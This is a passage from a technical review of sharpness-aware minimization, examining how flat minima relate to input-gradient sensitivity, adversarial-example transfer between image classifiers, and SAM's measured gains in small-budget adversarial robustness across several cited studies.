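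MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, saw this effect in ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained with cross-entropy. They measured the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of all the outputs' input gradients. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), sharpness almost vanished by the end of training, but the Jacobian norm stayed relatively large. Weight decay led to a sharper minimum with a smaller Jacobian norm and better generalisation.

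The inequality also covers only the training inputs. To extend it to an input x near a training input xᵢ, Ma and Ying look for a weight change V such that (W₁ + V)xᵢ = W₁x. The later layers then receive the same values from xᵢ with the changed weights as from x with the original weights, and V need not be larger than ‖W₁‖‖x − xᵢ‖/‖xᵢ‖. If the weight gradient stays moderate over weight changes of that size, the input gradient stays moderate at x. Low sharpness does not guarantee this condition, so they have to assume it.

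Even with that assumption, the guarantee is weak. It limits how far the output can move to the distance from the training input times a factor that grows with the numbers of weights and training examples. For their FashionMNIST network, with about 900,000 weights, 5,000 training images and a learning rate of 0.1, the simplest version of the result contains a factor of about 420,000, so the guarantee is useless for any realistic attack budget.

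An average can also hide a few very sensitive points. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. For a differentiable function with one output, it equals the greatest length of the input gradient at any input (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). If 49,999 training images have an input gradient of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 100, the mean squared length is only about 1.2, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

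Attacks on a deployed network start from new inputs, where the pattern can reverse. When Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, sharpness computed on the test images rose during training, and input sensitivity at those images rose with it. Sharpness was even higher on the test images that the network misclassified. Finally, the inequality limits the size of the input gradient but does not limit input curvature, which also affects how stable attributions are.

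### Extending the argument to every layer

Every linear layer multiplies its weights by the features it receives, so the same reasoning works throughout the network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, combined the layers in one inequality. They were studying geometric complexity, which is the squared length of the logits' input gradients, summed over the logits and averaged over the training data. For a network with one output, it is the left-hand side of Ma and Ying's bound. Their inequality for a single input is

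‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (T₁² + T₂² + …),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to all the weights and there is one T for each layer. With one output and no bias terms, T is the length of the features entering the layer, divided by the norm of the layer's weights and by the norm of those features' derivative with respect to the input.

In the model f(x) = uvx, T₁² is 1/u² and T₂² is 1/v². When uv = 1, their sum, the denominator of the all-layer bound, is u² + v². The squared weight gradient is also u² + v², so the bound is exactly 1 at every minimum. The all-layer inequality is therefore much tighter than the first-layer one, but it gives no better reason to prefer flat minima, because the denominator falls at the same rate as the sharpness. More generally, Dherin and colleagues state that pressure on the weight gradient passes to the input gradient if the denominator shrinks more slowly than the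 squared weight gradient.

Their experiments suggest that this often happens in practice. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using SGD with a penalty on ‖∇L‖², the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, geometric complexity fell as the penalty grew. SAM approximately penalises ‖∇L‖ when the weight radius ρ is small, so this experiment is a closer test of SAM than changing the learning rate. Geometric complexity also fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on the layers' norms and more noise in the training labels, so this effect is not specific to methods that target flatness.

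Larger learning rates and smaller batches also lowered geometric complexity, even though all the networks reached zero training loss. Dherin and colleagues attribute this to SGD's finite step size. A step with learning rate η approximately follows the gradient of L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², so ordinary training already includes a weak penalty that favors flat regions and grows with the learning rate.

### Measuring sensitivity across networks

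Chen and colleagues tested how well such bounds track real networks. They defined maximum local sensitivity for networks with several outputs. At each training input, it is the greatest rate at which a small input change can move the output vector, and they average this rate over the inputs. Their version of the first-layer bound is

maximum local sensitivity ≤ ‖W₁‖ · √(average of 1/‖xᵢ‖²) · √(tr H).

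VGG-11 was trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss at several learning rates and batch sizes. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness and sensitivity fell together. Larger learning rates and smaller batches lowered both.

They then trained 100 VGG-11 networks and 100 LeNets (a smaller convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and 100 four-layer fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, varying the learning rate, batch size and initial weights within each group. Sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness in all three groups. For the fully connected networks, however, sensitivity correlated negatively with the right-hand side of the bound. Since the correlation with sharpness was positive, the factor that multiplies sharpness in the bound must have caused the reversal. The first-layer bound therefore did not explain why sharpness predicted sensitivity in these experiments.

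Chen and colleagues found that in the fully connected networks, most of the bound's inaccuracy came from replacing the first-layer gradient with the full weight gradient, the step that adds u⁴ in the two-weight model. A bound that stopped before this step correlated positively with sensitivity. A network-wide version, which sums the output's sensitivity to each layer's input and takes all the layers' weights into account, also correlated positively with sensitivity in all three groups.

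Another remedy is to use a sharpness measure that does not change when the layers are rescaled. One such measure multiplies the norm of each layer's weights by the square root of that layer's share of the Hessian trace and adds the results. In the two-weight model, each layer contributes |uv| = 1, so the measure equals 2 at all three minima in the table. Chen and colleagues show that, close to an exact fit, this measure bounds a weighted sum of the sensitivities at each layer. They also derive a related bound from adaptive sharpness.

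Chen and colleagues examined the adaptive version in 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models. The models' developers had used cross-entropy, so the team measured sharpness by applying a squared loss to the finished networks. Models with lower adaptive sharpness generally had lower sensitivity, after scaling by the length of the input, though the MobileViT and FastViT families contained outliers. The unscaled measures showed no such correlation, so differences in weight scale can hide the relationship when architectures differ.

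SAM limits the Euclidean norm of the weight perturbation, so it does not directly target adaptive sharpness. The version that perturbs only the normalisation layers even raised adaptive sharpness in a WideResNet.

### The Hessian and the input-output Jacobian during training

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, also relate loss curvature to input smoothness, but MacDonald and colleagues point out that this proof, like Ma and Ying's, applies only where the gradient of a squared loss vanishes. Dherin and colleagues describe earlier work by Gamba and others, which found that the average input gradient and input curvature of the loss follow a double-descent curve, rising to a peak and then falling as the network gets larger. Dherin and colleagues saw the same pattern in geometric complexity when they widened ResNet-18. Input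 smoothness therefore depends on a network's size as well as on how flat its minimum is.

MacDonald and colleagues propose a looser connection that would hold throughout training and for cross-entropy as well. Previous measurements had shown that the largest Hessian eigenvalues come mainly from one part of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a three-layer network, the non-zero eigenvalues of this matrix are those of

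C (J₃J₂D₁D₁ᵀJ₂ᵀJ₃ᵀ + J₃D₂D₂ᵀJ₃ᵀ + D₃D₃ᵀ) Cᵀ.

Here each J describes how a layer's output changes with its input, each D describes how that output changes with the layer's weights, and C² is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The input-output Jacobian is J₃J₂J₁, so it shares most of its factors with this expression. MacDonald and colleagues therefore expect that, under certain conditions, the Jacobian shrinks as sharpness falls. They call this an ansatz, or working assumption, and do not prove it.

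The formula also shows how the connection can fail. C nearly vanishes when a network trained with cross-entropy becomes very confident. The D terms grow with the features entering each layer, so larger inputs can raise sharpness without making the function steeper. In small fully connected networks, halving the inputs made the Jacobian grow more during training but sharpness grow less. J₁ does not appear in the formula, so Ma and Ying's bound needs ‖W₁‖ as a separate factor.

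A small regression task illustrates the effect of the missing first layer. MacDonald and colleagues fitted eight points with four-layer networks, choosing initial weights that led to either a smooth or a jagged curve. The table gives averages over ten runs, with sharpness measured by λ₁.

| Activation function | Fit | Jacobian norm | Sharpness | First-layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | Jagged | 122 | 14,211 | 9.61 |
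| Rectifier | Smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.56 |
| Gaussian | Jagged | 327 | 13,518 | 9.09 |
| Gaussian | Smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.56 |

The smoother function had the flatter minimum with rectifiers but the sharper one with Gaussian activations, although those results varied widely between runs. The smooth Gaussian networks had very small first-layer weights, so their later layers had to be steeper to fit the points, much like the two-weight model at (½, 2). Multiplying sharpness by the squared first-layer norm, as Ma and Ying's bound does, gives about 1.1 million for the jagged Gaussian fit and 5,800 for the smooth one, which restores the expected order.

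Training data also set a lower bound on input sensitivity. If two training images are 5 units apart and their targets are 1.41 units apart, any network that fits both exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.28, however flat its minimum. MacDonald and colleagues use this bound to explain why sharpness tends to rise early in training, as the network learns to separate the classes. Label smoothing, which moves the targets closer together, reduced the early growth of both the Jacobian and sharpness in VGG-11.

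A network can also become less sensitive without reaching a flatter minimum. In further experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup (training on blends of two images) all reduced the Jacobian norm, at least at moderate strengths. Of the methods compared, only SAM consistently lowered sharpness as well.

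## Measured input smoothness of SAM-trained networks

Networks with equally flat minima can differ widely in input sensitivity, so whether SAM smooths a network has to be measured. The broadest comparison comes from research on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. It appears in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that compared SAM with adversarial training in the duality paper. Zhang and Hu's team trained networks by a range of methods and measured two properties of their input gradients.

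### Curvature and alignment

Input curvature is one of the properties Zhang and colleagues measured. At each image, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels, then averaged over images. They call a network smooth if this average is low, which means that the input gradient changes little around a typical image. The gradient may still be large, because a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature.

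The other property is gradient similarity, which compares two networks on the same image. If their input gradients are g₁ and g₂, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖‖g₂‖),

again averaged over images. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.14 is far above chance.

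Low curvature and gradient alignment between networks can each occur without the other. The functions f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ have no curvature, yet their gradients are perpendicular. Two identical copies of a highly curved network have a gradient similarity of 1. Good alignment is also no evidence of low sensitivity, because multiplying a network's output by ten makes its input gradient ten times longer without changing the gradient's direction.

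For CIFAR-10, the team trained 18-layer residual networks from scratch. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they fine-tuned 50-layer networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds. They compared SAM with adversarial training under ℓ2 budgets and with three penalties added to the loss:

- Input gradient regularisation (IR) penalises the length of the loss's input gradient.
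- Jacobian regularisation (JR) penalises the size of the logits' input gradients.
- Explicit gradient regularisation (ER) penalises the squared length of the loss's weight gradient.

The strength of SAM and the penalties was limited to keep clean accuracy above 90%. SAM's weight radius ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.2 to 3 on ImageNette.

### SAM against direct input penalties

SAM and the three penalties (IR, JR and ER) generally gave lower input curvature than standard training, and stronger settings tended to lower it further. IR and JR had by far the largest effects, especially on CIFAR-10, and these varied little between runs. SAM and ER had smaller and less consistent effects. Dherin and colleagues argued that regularizing the weight gradient also regularizes the input gradient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this effect exists but is "marginal and unstable".

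Adversarial training also lowered curvature reliably, with most of the reduction occurring at small perturbation budgets. Where the loss's input gradient is close to zero, an input change of ℓ2 length ε raises the loss by at most about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Training against such changes therefore penalises the measured curvature. SAM never alters an image, so it is unsurprising that it reduces input curvature less. SAM did have higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 95.2%, compared with 94.5% for JR, 94.4% for standard training and 92.8% for IR.

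Like sharpness, the curvature measure can shrink under cross-entropy as a network grows more confident, even while the logits become more sensitive to the input. A difference in curvature between two training methods can therefore partly reflect a difference in confidence.

Curvature is also a poor substitute for the gradient norm. Mixup mostly raised input curvature on CIFAR-10 in these experiments, but MacDonald and colleagues found that moderate amounts lowered the Jacobian norm. The results do not conflict, since the two teams used different networks and settings, but a finding about one quantity does not establish how the other behaves.

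### SAM's advantage in alignment

SAM did better on gradient similarity. Among networks of the same architecture, SAM-trained networks aligned better than standard ones did with networks from every training method tested. Excluding pairs trained by the same method, SAM also gave the best alignment with all networks except those trained with IR, JR or adversarial training. Networks from those three methods aligned especially well with one another.

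The advantage also held across architectures. The table shows the similarity between ResNet-18s trained in different ways and two versions of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Similarity to standard VGG-16 | Similarity to adversarially trained VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.131 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| JR | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| ER | 0.153 | 0.162 |
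| IR | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial, small budget | 0.139 | 0.178 |

IR produced some of the smoothest networks but did not increase their similarity to the standard VGG-16. Label smoothing lowered input curvature on both datasets but cut this similarity from 0.141 to 0.047. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods which alter the training images or labels teach the network a slightly different task, so its gradients become less similar to those of ordinary networks. Larger adversarial training budgets also reduced similarity.

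SAM leaves the training data unchanged, which may explain why it avoids this loss but doesn't explain why it improves on standard training. The team conjectures that a SAM solution behaves like an average over many plausible networks, so its gradient keeps what those networks have in common. They call this explanation speculative.

### Transfer between networks

Gradient similarity directly affects transfer, because an input change of length ε along the first network's gradient raises the second network's loss by approximately ε‖g₂‖ times the similarity. Replacing the standard ResNet-18 with the SAM-trained one raises the similarity to the standard VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, so the predicted rise in the VGG-16's loss is 39% larger. Curvature matters more for larger changes, because the gradient at the original image may not describe the loss farther away.

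Correlations across the CIFAR-10 source networks (those used to make the adversarial examples) fit this account. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, transfer correlated more strongly with gradient similarity (0.86 to 0.92, depending on the target network) than with smoothness (0.42 to 0.61). At 16/255, the ranges were 0.59 to 0.82 for similarity and 0.70 to 0.77 for smoothness.

Neither property gave a consistent ranking of methods. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 4/255, 54.3% of the adversarial examples made for a standard ResNet-18 also fooled a ResNet-50, compared with 76.1% for SAM, 74.2% for JR and 62.3% for IR. On ImageNette at ℓ∞ 8/255, with VGG-16 as the target, the figures were 28.7% for standard training, 58.7% for SAM, 68.5% for JR and 62.5% for IR.

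Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (*Going Further*, 2023) studied SAM with an unusually large weight radius ρ, reported as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix, compared with the usual 0.05. They chose the radius for its effect on transfer, using separate validation networks. The table gives results for ResNet-50 source networks at ℓ∞ 4/255, averaged over ten target networks per dataset.

| Dataset | Training of the source network | Transfer rate | Clean accuracy of the source network |
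|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.1% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM, large ρ | 85.5% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | SGD | 17.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet | SAM, large ρ | 48.8% | 74.5% |

Better accuracy cannot explain these gains. On ImageNet the SAM-trained network was less accurate than the SGD-trained one, and on CIFAR-10 the two were about equal. On CIFAR-10, SAM with the usual radius reached a higher clean accuracy (95.3%) but transferred less well than SAM with the large radius.

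Another possible explanation is that any strong regularisation would have the same effect. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained residual networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with seven levels of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005. For the two larger sizes, transfer was best at 0.0005, the level used to train the target networks. The smallest size did better with less weight decay. Heavier weight decay did not help, so SAM's effect is more specific than regularisation in general. But this does not show that flatness is responsible, because SAM also changes other properties, such as feature rank.

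Ordinary SGD training on CIFAR-10 provides some further evidence that flatness helps transfer. Whenever Gubri and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace dropped abruptly and transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly again as transfer declined. Moving the cut to a different epoch moved the transfer peak too, and a constant learning rate produced no peak. This is still a correlation, because a lower learning rate changes more than sharpness.

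Large-ρ SAM improved transfer least when the target had a very different architecture. On ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, it raised the transfer rate from 44.5% to 85.7% against another ResNet-50, but only from 1.8% to 4.0% against a vision transformer. A source network trained adversarially with a very small budget reached 17.4% against the same transformer, so a different architecture protects the target only partially.

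These results mean that keeping a network's weights secret protects it less than tests with SGD-trained source networks suggest. Zhang and colleagues also tested three commercial image-recognition services, using ImageNette images with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 16/255. Transfer rates were 13.4%, 53.8% and 52.2% with a standard source network, and 16.4%, 59.2% and 68.2% with a SAM-trained one. A robustness test that relies on transferred examples should therefore include SAM-trained source networks, or it may overstate the target's safety. The experiments mainly used SAM for the source networks, so they do not show whether a SAM-trained network is itself harder to fool.

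### Input-gradient norms

Few studies directly compare input-gradient norms after SAM and after SGD, and no dedicated comparison from 2025 or 2026 has been found. MacDonald and colleagues included SAM in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it lowered both the Jacobian norm and sharpness. The other evidence that SAM shrinks input gradients is indirect.

The nearest substitute is an experiment by Dherin and colleagues, who penalised the squared weight gradient, the same kind of penalty as ER, and saw the logits' input gradients shrink. To isolate the penalty's effect, they trained without momentum, data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule, but most of their experiments gave similar results when repeated with momentum or Adam. Growing confidence alone could not have caused the fall, because they measured the gradients of the logits. Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature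 of the loss instead, which may be why they found a weaker effect from the same kind of penalty. Neither result shows how large SAM's own effect is, because SAM only approximately penalises the weight gradient.

In *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nicholson (2026) applied SAM to a smooth version of spiking neural networks, whose units normally emit all-or-nothing pulses. When hard pulses replaced the smooth units after training, accuracy on a set of handwritten digits recorded by an event camera was 94.7% with SAM and 65.7% without it. This shows tolerance to a change inside the network, not to a change in its input. Nicholson also proves that small weight gradients limit input gradients at an example if the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights is well conditioned there, but presents this as a testable explanation, not as a guaranteed consequence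 of SAM.

A short derivation shows what such a condition can and cannot do. For one example, the weight gradient of the loss is Jᵀe, as before, and the input gradient is Kᵀe, where K is the input-output Jacobian. If Jᵀe is always at least s times as long as e, then

‖Kᵀe‖ ≤ (‖K‖ / s) · ‖Jᵀe‖.

A smaller weight gradient tightens this bound by forcing e, the error in the predicted probabilities, to be small. The network may only be assigning a higher probability to the correct answer, with no change in K, which describes how steeply the logits respond to the input.

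*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) provides more indirect evidence. In a ResNet-18, SAM markedly reduced the norms of the last layer's weights and of the features entering that layer. Smaller last-layer weights shrink the logits' input gradients, unless steeper earlier layers offset the reduction. But smaller gradients may not make the network harder to fool. Halving all the logits halves their input gradients but leaves every predicted class unchanged, so an attacker must change the input by just as much to alter the prediction.

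Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that SAM sometimes leads to sharper minima, so the argument that SAM finds flat minima, and that flatness in turn leads to small input gradients, can also fail at its first step.

When SAM built on SGD is compared with ordinary Adam, a difference in smoothness could come from the base optimiser rather than from SAM. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) compared upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of networks trained with SGD and two adaptive optimisers, Adam and RMSProp. SGD gave the smallest bound on every dataset and architecture tested.

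## SAM without adversarial training: the robustness experiments

The direct test of SAM is to attack the networks it produces, because a network with smaller input gradients is not necessarily harder to fool. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM-trained networks resisted small attacks better than SGD-trained ones, although training included no altered images. They and three more co-authors expanded this workshop paper into the 2024 duality paper by Yihao Zhang and colleagues.

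### The main results

Both papers mainly use an 18-layer residual network, trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The weight radius ρ was usually between 0.1 and 0.4, well above the common default of 0.05. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks adversarially, using PGD. Each result is the average of three runs that differed by less than half a point.

The table gives the 2024 results, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 32/255.

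| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

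With ρ = 0.4, SAM's robust accuracy was 20.1 points above SGD's on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points above it on CIFAR-100, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Adversarial training gave much higher robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 18 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM at ρ = 0.4 had a robust accuracy of 10.3%, compared with 2.5% for SGD, but this was still well below the 32.8% reached with ℓ2 adversarial training.

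On CIFAR-10, switching from 10-step PGD to the stronger AutoAttack at the same budget lowered SGD's accuracy from 41.5% to 31.7% and SAM's from 58.6% to 51.8%. SAM's lead grew, so a weak attack does not explain it. SAM also helped against other kinds of attack, raising accuracy from SGD's 35.2% to 54.9% under StAdv, which warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels and uses no gradients, accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 14.3%.

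### SGD, Adam and the choice of baseline

Zhang and colleagues begin by reporting that robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. But SAM is normally added to SGD, which scored 11.4%, so replacing Adam with SGD accounts for 8 of the 22 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap between Adam and SGD (17.8 points) is almost as large as the gap between SGD and SAM.

Avery Ma, Yangchen Pan and Amir-massoud Farahmand had already found a similar difference on seven datasets, in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They averaged accuracy under random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-100 the average was about 56% with SGD, 45% with Adam and 48% with RMSProp. Clean accuracy differed much less between the three optimisers.

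They attribute this to training data leaving some of a network's behaviour undetermined. Natural images consist mostly of low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the picture. Removing certain other frequencies from the training images barely affects clean accuracy, so the loss barely constrains how the network responds to them. That response then depends on the optimiser.

For example, suppose a linear model must output the first pixel's value in two-pixel images where the second pixel is always half as bright as the first. Any weights with w₁ + ½w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes w₁ twice as much as w₂ and ends at (0.8, 0.4). Sign gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam that changes every weight by the same amount, ends at (⅔, ⅔). The two models agree on all such images, but an ℓ2 change of length ε can shift the output by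 up to 0.89ε after gradient descent and up to 0.94ε after sign gradient descent.

The evidence from deep networks is less clear. On CIFAR-100, the Lipschitz bound was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam. A difference of less than 4% in a loose bound is a weak explanation for a 10-point gap in robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training with a small budget

Zhang and colleagues propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy has priority. But the adversarially trained networks in the table above were trained on much larger attacks than the test attack, which reduced their clean accuracy. The researchers also tried adversarial training with smaller perturbation budgets on CIFAR-100, again testing with AutoAttack at ℓ2 32/255.

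| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Adversarial training at ℓ∞ 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points relative to SGD and reached nearly twice SAM's robust accuracy. At ℓ2 16/255, the drop in clean accuracy was only 2.2 points. The much larger budget of ℓ2 128/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 10 points without improving robustness to this attack.

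On CIFAR-10, weak adversarial training barely reduces clean accuracy. In the workshop paper, Wei and colleagues measured 94.6% clean accuracy with SGD, 94.7% with SAM at ρ = 0.4 and 94.5% with adversarial training at ℓ2 16/255. Under 10-step PGD at ℓ2 32/255, the same three networks scored 51.7%, 64.4% and 84.5%. Weak adversarial training would therefore be a better defence than SAM against attacks of this size, unless it requires too much computation. Ten-step adversarial training adds ten gradient computations to each update, whereas SAM adds one.

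### Larger attack budgets

The CIFAR experiments in both papers used at most a quarter of the usual perturbation budgets, which are ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 128/255. Even in that range, SAM's advantage shrank quickly as the budget grew. Wei and colleagues found that under PGD on CIFAR-10, SAM at ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy from SGD's 39.6% to 56.1% at ℓ∞ 1/255, but only from 8.9% to 15.6% at 2/255. By linear interpolation, accuracy falls by half, to about 50%, at roughly 0.8/255 for SGD and 1.15/255 for SAM. Adversarial training at ℓ∞ 1/255 still gave 75.5% accuracy at 2/255.

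In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the usual ℓ∞ budget. They trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.3 and an 18-layer one on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ρ = 0.1. They attacked with 100-step PGD and used a budget of 8/255 for adversarial training.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | SGD | SAM | Adversarial training |
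|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 47.7% | 64.0% | not reported |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 17.5% | 29.4% | 82.1% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 4.0% | 8.3% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SAM's benefit disappeared by 5/255. On SVHN, some of the benefit remained at 8/255, but the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of images.

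The attack was targeted, meaning it pushed each image towards one particular wrong class. Such an attack can fail on an image that could more easily be pushed into another wrong class, so these figures may overstate robust accuracy. This could partly explain why the SGD-trained network did much better at 1/255 than the one in the duality paper, which scored 37.9% under PGD, although the architectures also differ. The possible overestimate makes the result at 8/255 more convincing, since a stronger attack could only lower SAM's score of 0.6%.

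### Replications and inconsistent figures

Crawford and colleagues independently confirm that SAM helps against small attacks. In the ImageNet transformers that Müller and colleagues trained, ordinary SAM also roughly doubled accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.5/255.

In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the SAM runs at ρ = 0.4 and attacked the trained networks with PGD. On CIFAR-10 they measured robust accuracy of 55.5% at ℓ∞ 1/255 and 64.3% at ℓ2 32/255, close to the workshop paper's 56.1% and 64.4%. They did not attack an SGD-trained network, so their results confirm SAM's robust accuracy but not its gain over SGD.

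Their ℓ2 result is higher than the 58.6% in the duality paper. The two earlier papers differ even more on SGD, reporting 51.7% in 2023 and 41.5% in 2024 under what appears to be the same ℓ2 attack. Wang and colleagues point out that neither paper gives the attack's step size, so they had to take it from the published code. A difference in step size may explain the gap, because step size affects how effective a given number of PGD steps is.

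Wang and colleagues tested a variant called loss-equated SAM. It chooses ρ at each step so that the climb should raise the loss by a fixed amount, σ, whereas ordinary SAM climbs a fixed distance. To first order, a climb of length ρ raises the loss by ρ‖∇L‖, so it sets ρ to about σ/‖∇L‖, up to a maximum. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reached flatter minima than ordinary SAM, with a lower λ₁ and trace. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with SAM, so the extra flatness came with only a small gain in robustness.

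The duality paper also gives conflicting AutoAttack accuracies for SAM at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, with 47.8% in its main table and 57.8% in a table comparing SAM variants. The lower figure is more plausible, because the same network scored 53.5% under 10-step PGD and AutoAttack should be at least as strong. It is also closer to the results at neighboring values of ρ, which are 48.1% at ρ = 0.2 and 51.8% at ρ = 0.4.

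The gain was much smaller for other architectures. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy by 11.9 points in the 18-layer network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% in a WideResNet and from 21.3% to 24.2% in DeiT, a vision transformer. The DeiT result is weak evidence about well-trained transformers, since clean accuracy was only about 69%. The attack budget is also uncertain, because the table's caption gives it as 1/255 but the scores for the 18-layer network match those at ℓ2 32/255.

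### The robust-feature model

Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's effect with a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One robust feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and a small attack cannot change its sign. The other n features are non-robust, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is the strength of the feature, not the learning rate. When η is small, each non-robust feature is only a weak clue to the label, but many of them together are a strong one. An attacker can shift all of them slightly towards the wrong class.

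A linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁. Its reliance on the robust feature is the robust-feature weight,

W = w₁ / (w₂ + … + wₙ₊₁).

The most accurate classifier weights each feature by the evidence it provides. The robust feature changes the log-odds of the label by ln(p/(1 − p)) in one direction or the other, and a non-robust feature with value xᵢ changes them by 2ηxᵢ. Under standard training, this gives

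W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε smaller than η can reduce the strength of every non-robust feature from η to η − ε. Adversarial training therefore leads to

W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε)),

which is larger. For SAM with a small weight radius ρ, Zhang and colleagues derive

W ≈ (1 + ⅔ρ²) · ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).

All three methods use the same features, but SAM and adversarial training both rely more on the robust one.

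Suppose that p = 0.9, n = 100 and η = 0.1. The robust-feature weight is 0.110 under standard training, 0.111 under SAM with ρ = 0.1, and 0.220 under adversarial training with ε = 0.05. The standard classifier has an accuracy of 93.0% on clean inputs and 87.8% under an attack with ε = 0.05. The adversarially trained classifier has 91.1% and 90.1%. SAM raises robust accuracy over standard training by only about 0.05 points. The model thus predicts the right direction for SAM's effect, but the predicted effect is hundreds of times smaller than the 20 points seen on CIFAR-10.

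The correct prediction is even smaller, because the proof contains an error. With the non-robust weights fixed at 1, the proof uses the factor exp(−w₁²) where it should use exp(−w₁²/2n). With the correct factor, the term ⅔ρ² becomes approximately ρ²/(3n). For n = 100 this is 200 times smaller, and SAM raises the robust-feature weight only from 0.109861 to 0.109865.

The size of the effect also depends on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but makes a given ρ ten times smaller relative to the weights. In the model, SAM perturbs only w₁, whereas real SAM perturbs every weight. The model works better as an illustration of what relying on robust features means than as an explanation of the measured gains.

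### Shared features or individual blind spots

Crawford and colleagues dispute the idea that SAM teaches a network more robust features. They distinguish two ways an attack can succeed. It may alter a fragile pattern that helps predict the label and that similar networks also use, or it may exploit an "adversarial bug", their term for a flaw specific to one network.

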